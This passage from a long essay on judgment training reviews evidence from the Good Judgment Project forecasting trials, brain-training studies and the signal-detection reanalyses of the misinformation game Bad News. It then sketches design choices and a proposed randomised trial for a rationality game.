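More frequent updating is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because training still predicted accuracy after Chang and colleagues adjusted for the number of updates. In *How does training improve individual forecasts?*, Karimi Motahhar and Gruca (2025) examined only each person's first forecast on a question, using 39,481 forecasts from two years. In both years, training reduced the tendency to give probabilities that were too extreme, such as 5% instead of 15%, or 95% instead of 85%. Trained people therefore made better-calibrated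 forecasts even before updating them.

Extra effort doesn't seem to explain the gain either. In the fourth year, trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on the tournament and untrained forecasters 4.1, which was not a significant difference.

It is less clear which lessons helped. When trained forecasters labelled the reasoning behind their forecasts, those who cited comparison classes tended to be more accurate. But forecasters chose when to use these comparisons, and a good comparison class may be easier to find for some questions. In the first year, scenario training worked as well as probability training. The two courses had different emphases, but both warned about biases.

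Scores on the Raven's matrices puzzles, which brain trainers hope to raise, significantly predicted accuracy in the first two years but not in the last two. Skill with numbers and probabilities predicted accuracy more consistently. Most of the volunteers had graduate degrees, which probably limited the range of their puzzle scores, but training in forecasting still looks like a more direct way to improve forecasts than capacity training.

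The gains count as near transfer in the type of task, because the researchers designed the training to improve tournament forecasts and then measured those forecasts. The transfer was farther on Barnett and Ceci's other dimensions, since trained forecasters were still ahead months later and the questions covered events that the training's designers could not have anticipated. The researchers didn't test whether trained forecasters also became better at judging medical risks or the chance that their own plans would succeed.

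Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, advertises much larger gains. In a handout, it reports that its workshop graduates were 33% more accurate than untrained people who joined its forecasting site at the same time and answered the same questions (Good Judgment, 2023). The handout doesn't mention random assignment, and people who attend a forecasting workshop are probably more motivated than those who just sign up to the site. The 6% to 12% gains found with random assignment are a better guide to what brief training can do.

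### When only the group improves

Groups can forecast better than their average member without anyone learning anything. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and it happens. On the simple version of the Brier score, where lower is better, they score 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.087. Their average forecast, 0.733, scores 0.071.

This is not a lucky example. For any set of forecasts,

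average individual score – score of the average forecast = variance of the forecasts

The variance here is 0.016, the gap between 0.087 and 0.071. If the event had not happened, all the scores would have been much worse, but the average forecast would still have beaten the average individual by 0.016. The average forecast does not necessarily beat the best individual, who scored 0.01 when the event happened.

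In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute the Good Judgment Project's victory to a combination of training, teamwork, choosing the best forecasters and using algorithms to combine their forecasts. A better group result therefore isn't evidence that training has transferred to individuals. The evidence for training comes from the randomised comparison of individuals, and the victory adds little to it.

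### Weighing advice and repeated evidence

People can also learn to combine opinions themselves. Suppose two people estimate a distance, and their errors are unrelated and typically about 10 miles (a standard deviation of 10). If one of them averages the two estimates, the typical error falls to about 7 miles, but if they give their own estimate 80% of the weight, it falls only to about 8.

The benefit of combining pieces of evidence depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a rumour has a 20% chance of being true, and a newspaper report is three times as likely to appear if the rumour is true as if it is false. The report raises the probability to 43%. A second report based on separate evidence of the same strength would raise it to 69%. But if the second newspaper copied the first, the probability should stay at 43%.

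The Good Judgment Project taught the value of averaging independent evidence, but Chang and colleagues did not test that lesson separately. Neither their experiment nor the calibration trials measured whether training helped people weigh advice or recognise repeated evidence, so they provide no evidence that these skills transfer. The information integration measure in the exercise-and-games trial didn't test these skills either, despite its name.

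Calibration practice may not be enough to teach these skills. A person who counts copied reports twice would learn from feedback that they are overconfident, but not why. If they then lowered all their estimates, they would give too little weight to independent reports.

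## What the cases imply for designing and testing a rationality game

Most brain games train memory or attention, and most judgment training doesn't use games, so designers of a rationality game have to learn from both. The table compares the main cases by the farthest outcome that improved, the one least like the training.

| Case | What people practised | Farthest outcome that improved | Comparison | How long it lasted |
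|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual n-back (Redick and colleagues) | Memory for positions and letters | None beyond the game | Active and passive controls | – |
| Lumosity (Hardy and colleagues) | Varied brain games | Short cognitive tests | Crosswords | Tested only at the end |
| Lumosity (Kable and colleagues) | Varied brain games | None beyond the games | Video games | – |
| Mainz classrooms | Visuospatial memory | Entry to the academic track | Ordinary lessons | 3–4 years |
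| ACTIVE speed training | Visual speed | Dementia diagnoses (uncertain) | No contact | Up to 20 years |
| *Missing* in Paris | Looking for contrary evidence | One unannounced business decision | Students yet to play, not randomised | Days, unclear after 6 weeks |
| Michigan statistics course | Rules of statistics | Answers in an unannounced phone survey | Students starting the course | End of semester |
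| Florida State class | Five rules of reasoning | Judgments of new arguments | Other classes, not randomised | 16 months |
| Analysts' calibration course | Matching confidence to accuracy | Less overconfidence on one of two tasks | None | Tested only at the end |
| Good Judgment Project | Rules of probability | Forecasts of real events | Randomised untrained group | Months |

Most of the capacity training improved nothing beyond the games or short cognitive tests. Rule training more often improved the judgments it targeted, sometimes even when people did not know they were being tested.

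There are exceptions for both capacity training and teaching explicit rules. The Mainz and ACTIVE results are the most surprising successes for capacity training, but neither concerns judgment and each comes from a single trial. The calibration course taught explicit rules, yet it made analysts less confident even on questions where they were already underconfident.

The table also makes rule training look better than the evidence warrants. The n-back and Lumosity trials had active control groups, while the students in Paris and Florida chose their own sessions or classes. Only the Good Judgment Project tested rule training with random assignment, real events and months of follow-up.

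The effects of rule training were much smaller when the test was hidden or used real events. They were about 0.3 standard deviations in Paris, in the phone survey and among newcomers to the Good Judgment Project, while most of the effects in Florida were two to five times as large. The three smaller figures measure different things, so they are close partly by luck, but 0.3 is a sensible effect size to plan for.

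### Choices for the designer

The next table lists six design choices. "Tested" means an experiment compared training with and without the feature, and "plausible" means a case suggests the feature may help, but nobody tested its effect separately in that case.

| Design choice | Case behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Teach an explicit rule | Lessons on the law of large numbers beat no training | Tested |
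| Vary the surface story | Two weeks later, people used that law best in the subject they had practised | Plausible |
| Give personal feedback | It helped players of *Bad News*, but scores did not improve calibration | Tested, mixed results |
| Mix problem types | The Florida State class mixed problems for different rules | Plausible |
| Practise recognising when a rule applies | A dropped pencil made students think of chance in the restaurant problem | Plausible |
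| Repeat the training later | A second session helped with *MACBETH* but not with *Heuristica* | Tested, mixed results |

Suppose a game teaches players to ask how common a problem is before they trust a warning. One level could be about a medical test and the next about a bank's fraud alerts. If 1 payment in 200 is fraudulent, and the alert catches 90% of frauds but also flags 2% of honest payments, then 2,000 payments would produce 9 correct alerts and about 40 false ones. An alert is right only about 18% of the time. The feedback could show this figure next to the player's estimate and explain the difference.

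A later level could include a problem about sunk costs, so that players have to work out which rule they need. It could also include a bank where half the payments are fraudulent. The same alert would be right 98% of the time at that bank, so a player who had only learned to distrust alerts would give the wrong answer.

Some useful rules are about where to find more evidence. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of lessons in judging whether a source is credible. The average effect was 0.42, but effects varied so much that a similar new study could plausibly find anything from –0.33 to 1.17. The largest effects came from teaching "lateral reading", in which readers leave a web page to see what other sites say about its source. Lessons that used the open internet also worked better, which is a reason to make practice resemble the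 situations where players will need the rule.

### Catching more false headlines without better judgment

*Bad News* is a free browser game about misinformation that people have played more than a million times. The player spends about 15 minutes as a producer of fake news, trying to gain followers without losing credibility. The player learns six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The developers call this inoculation because a weak dose of manipulation should help people resist stronger doses.

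In the first large study, published in 2019, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of five news items before and after the game. They trusted the three false items less afterwards and hardly changed their ratings of the two true ones. This suggests better judgment, although players can also catch more false items just by becoming more suspicious of everything.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators, separates the two. Discrimination, or sensitivity, is the ability to tell true items from false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to give one answer, such as "false". Researchers can calculate both from the share of false items a player flags (H) and the share of true items the player flags by mistake (F). Slides by Pfänder and Altay (2025), *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the standard formulas:

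d′ = z(H) – z(F)

c = –½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(30%) is –0.52. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the player flags items more readily.

Suppose players flag 60% of false news items and 30% of true ones before a game, and 75% and 45% after it. The last two rows of the table show how often they would be right on two sets of news items.

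| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False items flagged | 60% | 75% |
| True items flagged | 30% | 45% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.14 | –0.27 |
| Correct answers on a test with 9 false and 3 true items | 62.5% | 70% |
| Correct answers in a news feed with 1 false item in 10 | 69% | 57% |

The players are hardly any better at telling true from false. They are more suspicious, which raises their test score because most of the test's items are false. In the news feed, where most items are true, the same suspicion makes them wrong more often. The mix of nine false and three true items is realistic for such a test, since the developers have used it in their own experiments.

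Comparing the change on false items with the change on true ones can still make greater suspicion look like better discrimination. Suppose players go from flagging 64% of false items and 5% of true ones to flagging 80% and 13%. The gap grows from 59 to 67 points, but d′ stays at about 2.0. Greater suspicion had less effect on the true items because players were close to flagging few of them.

### The reanalysis of *Bad News*

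In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) applied this theory to five papers on *Bad News* and a similar game about Covid-19, *Go Viral!*. The players had rated items from 1 to 7, so the researchers measured discrimination with the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If a player lowers every rating by one point, the score doesn't change because the items stay in the same order.

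Discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations among players and 0.09 in the control groups, most of which played *Tetris*. The difference of 0.08 was not significant, but its 95% interval was roughly –0.22 to 0.38, so the reanalysis does not rule out a useful improvement. The games did make players more suspicious. Their response bias shifted towards "false" by 0.57, compared with 0.16 among controls, a significant difference of 0.41.

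The large 2019 study was one of the few to show better discrimination. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think the choice of items explains this. The true items were well-known news that players already trusted, while the researchers had invented the false ones, so suspicion could affect players' judgments of the false items more.

An independent test had similar results. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) describes four replications by student teams in Canada, with 353 people who played either *Bad News* or *Tetris*. The teams included more true posts than the original experiment had. After *Bad News*, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false posts and 0.51 for true ones, and players did not get better at telling the two apart.

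Even a test that measures discrimination properly can mislead if the items shown after the game are easier than those shown before it. In a study of 1,002 people in India, discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations after playing *Bad News*, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants, randomly varied which set came first, and found no significant change in discrimination or response bias. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.3, so easier headlines may well explain the earlier gain, although the two studies also recruited people differently.

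### The developers' reply

The developers and their colleagues accepted that suspicion of true news was a problem and tried to fix it. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a short exercise they added to the end of the game, in which players rated more posts and learned whether each rating was right.

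In the first of two randomised experiments, everyone played *Bad News* but only half got feedback. A week later, the feedback group rated false posts as less reliable and true posts as more reliable than the other group did, after adjusting for initial ratings. The second experiment compared three kinds of feedback, and the version that also asked players to name the manipulation technique worked least well, perhaps because it distracted them from judging reliability. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that more detailed feedback is better.

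Leder and colleagues also added feedback to the public versions of *Bad News* and a related game, *Harmony Square*. Trust in true news fell without feedback and rose with it. These comparisons weren't randomised, because the researchers collected the data at different times.

The improvement looks smaller when measured with signal detection analysis. In the three public tests of *Bad News* with feedback, the gap between average ratings of true and false items grew by 0.27 to 0.33 standard deviations. Discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, improved by 0.06, 0.06 and 0.19, and one of the 0.06 gains was not significant.

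The feedback exercise also gave players practice at the test's task, since they rated posts in both. None of the experiments had a group that got feedback without playing, so they can't show whether the game was necessary. An earlier trial, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, included practice with feedback on many true and false examples. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, neither this practice nor *Bad News* improved discrimination compared with no training.

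The two sides also disagree about how much harm suspicion does. The critics warn that people who distrust true information might refuse vaccines. Leder and colleagues reply that someone who lowers their rating of a true headline from 6.5 to 6 out of 7 still trusts it, and that nobody has shown that a short, humorous game makes people reject established facts. This is a good answer to the most alarming warnings, but it isn't evidence that the original game taught players to tell true from false.

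### Two meta-analyses with opposite answers

Researchers have since pooled many more experiments without settling the question. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2025) analysed individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people in *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*. Inoculation made people more likely to call information false but no better at telling true information from false. Feedback had no significant effect on either outcome.

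Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (online October 2025; journal issue dated February 2026). Across 33 experiments with 37,025 people, both games and videos improved discrimination without increasing response bias.

The psychologist Tom Stafford finds the second analysis impressive but points out that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation, so they could share a flaw. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, he gives the example of false items with clear but unrealistic signs of being false. People could learn to spot those signs and score better in every experiment without getting better at judging real news. Combining the experiments makes the average more precise but would not remove a shared flaw.

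Stafford's concern is a good reason to give extra weight to independent trials such as the Canadian one. But these trials are much smaller and mostly tested *Bad News* without feedback, so they provide little evidence about inoculation videos or improved versions of the game. The original game's main effect was probably to increase suspicion, and newer versions may do better.

Sun and colleagues also found that paying people improved their discrimination without making them more suspicious. Some mistakes on these tests therefore seem to come from a lack of effort, so a game could raise players' scores just by making them try harder, without teaching them anything.

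People may not need to be more suspicious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled results from 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

The same problem can affect any test of rationality in which the same kind of answer is always right. If giving up is the right answer to every sunk-cost problem, players who have learned to always give up will get full marks. A fair test would include projects that are still worth finishing, just as the Florida State study included sound arguments.

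### A trial that could show transfer

A convincing trial could improve on the Paris experiment, in which students chose when to play and the cautious decision happened to be right. A university could offer its students free training in decision-making and randomly assign them to one of two games. One would teach players to look for evidence against their ideas. The other would be equally long and entertaining but would teach another skill that sounds useful for decisions, such as negotiation.

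Before the trial, the researchers would ask other students what they expected each game to improve, and adjust the control game or its description until the expectations matched. They would ask the participants the same questions right after they played, mixed with questions about many other abilities to avoid revealing what the trial was testing.

Three months later, the students would work on a business case in an ordinary course, with different staff and no mention of the games. They would have agreed at the start to take part in exercises whose purpose they would learn only afterwards. There should be no reminders or practice tests in between, because these could prolong an effect. In one experiment that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, players of *Bad News* remained more suspicious after 13 weeks, but they had taken several tests during that time. In another, players took no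 tests between the first day and the ninth week, and the extra suspicion had faded by then.

To check for overcorrection, the researchers would randomly give each student one of two versions of the case. The evidence shows that the team should withdraw from the race in one version and compete in the other. The table shows invented results for the share of students who choose correctly.

| Right choice | Control game | If the game improves reasoning | If the game only adds caution |
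|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | 28% | 41% | 41% |
| Compete | 60% | 73% | 47% |

Only the second version separates better reasoning from caution. The two versions should be about equally difficult, and a pilot study could check this.

For an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference in one version, a trial would need about 205 students per group to see that version. Each student sees only one of the two versions, so the trial would need about 410 students per group, or 820 in total, before allowing for dropout. This is nearly three times as many as the Paris analysis included, but far fewer than a trial would need to detect the tiny effect brain training could be expected to have on decisions.

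The researchers should state in advance that the decision is the main outcome and include in the analysis everyone they assigned to a game, even those who stopped playing. They could also add a third group that learns the same rules from a text. In the Dutch detective study, text worked about as well as the game in half the time, so a university would want to know whether the game was worth building.

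### Changing the decision instead of the person

Besides training, changing how a choice is presented, which researchers call choice architecture, can improve decisions. In the virus problem, a laboratory could train doctors to consider base rates, or it could print on every positive result that only about 1 in 51 people with this result has the virus.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. Training, warnings or feedback were tested in 32, choice architecture in 62, and a combination of the two approaches in 6. Both approaches reduced many kinds of bias, but no experiment compared them directly, so nobody knows which works better for a given decision.

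Choice architecture has been tested in larger and more realistic studies than training, warnings and feedback have. Its studies had an average of 2,254 participants, compared with 232, and 35% were field experiments, compared with 16%. Researchers therefore know more about how choice architecture performs outside the laboratory, though this doesn't show that it works better. Only two of the 100 experiments tested decisions by groups, although organisations often decide in groups.

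Choice architecture and training suit different situations. Choice architecture takes no extra effort from the person deciding, but somebody else has to know which option is less biased and control how the choice is presented. A hospital can redesign its test reports because it knows the same problem will recur, but it has no control over a conversation in which a friend recommends a miracle cure. A trained person could use the rule in that conversation, but only if they remembered it and noticed that it applied.

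The racing case would be a good place to compare the approaches. Researchers could randomly assign students to the training game or the control game, and to either the two separate graphs used in Paris or a single graph showing all the races by temperature. This would show how much each approach helps and whether they work better together. If the single graph helped most, a racing team would do better to redraw its graphs than to train its staff, at least for decisions it knows are coming.
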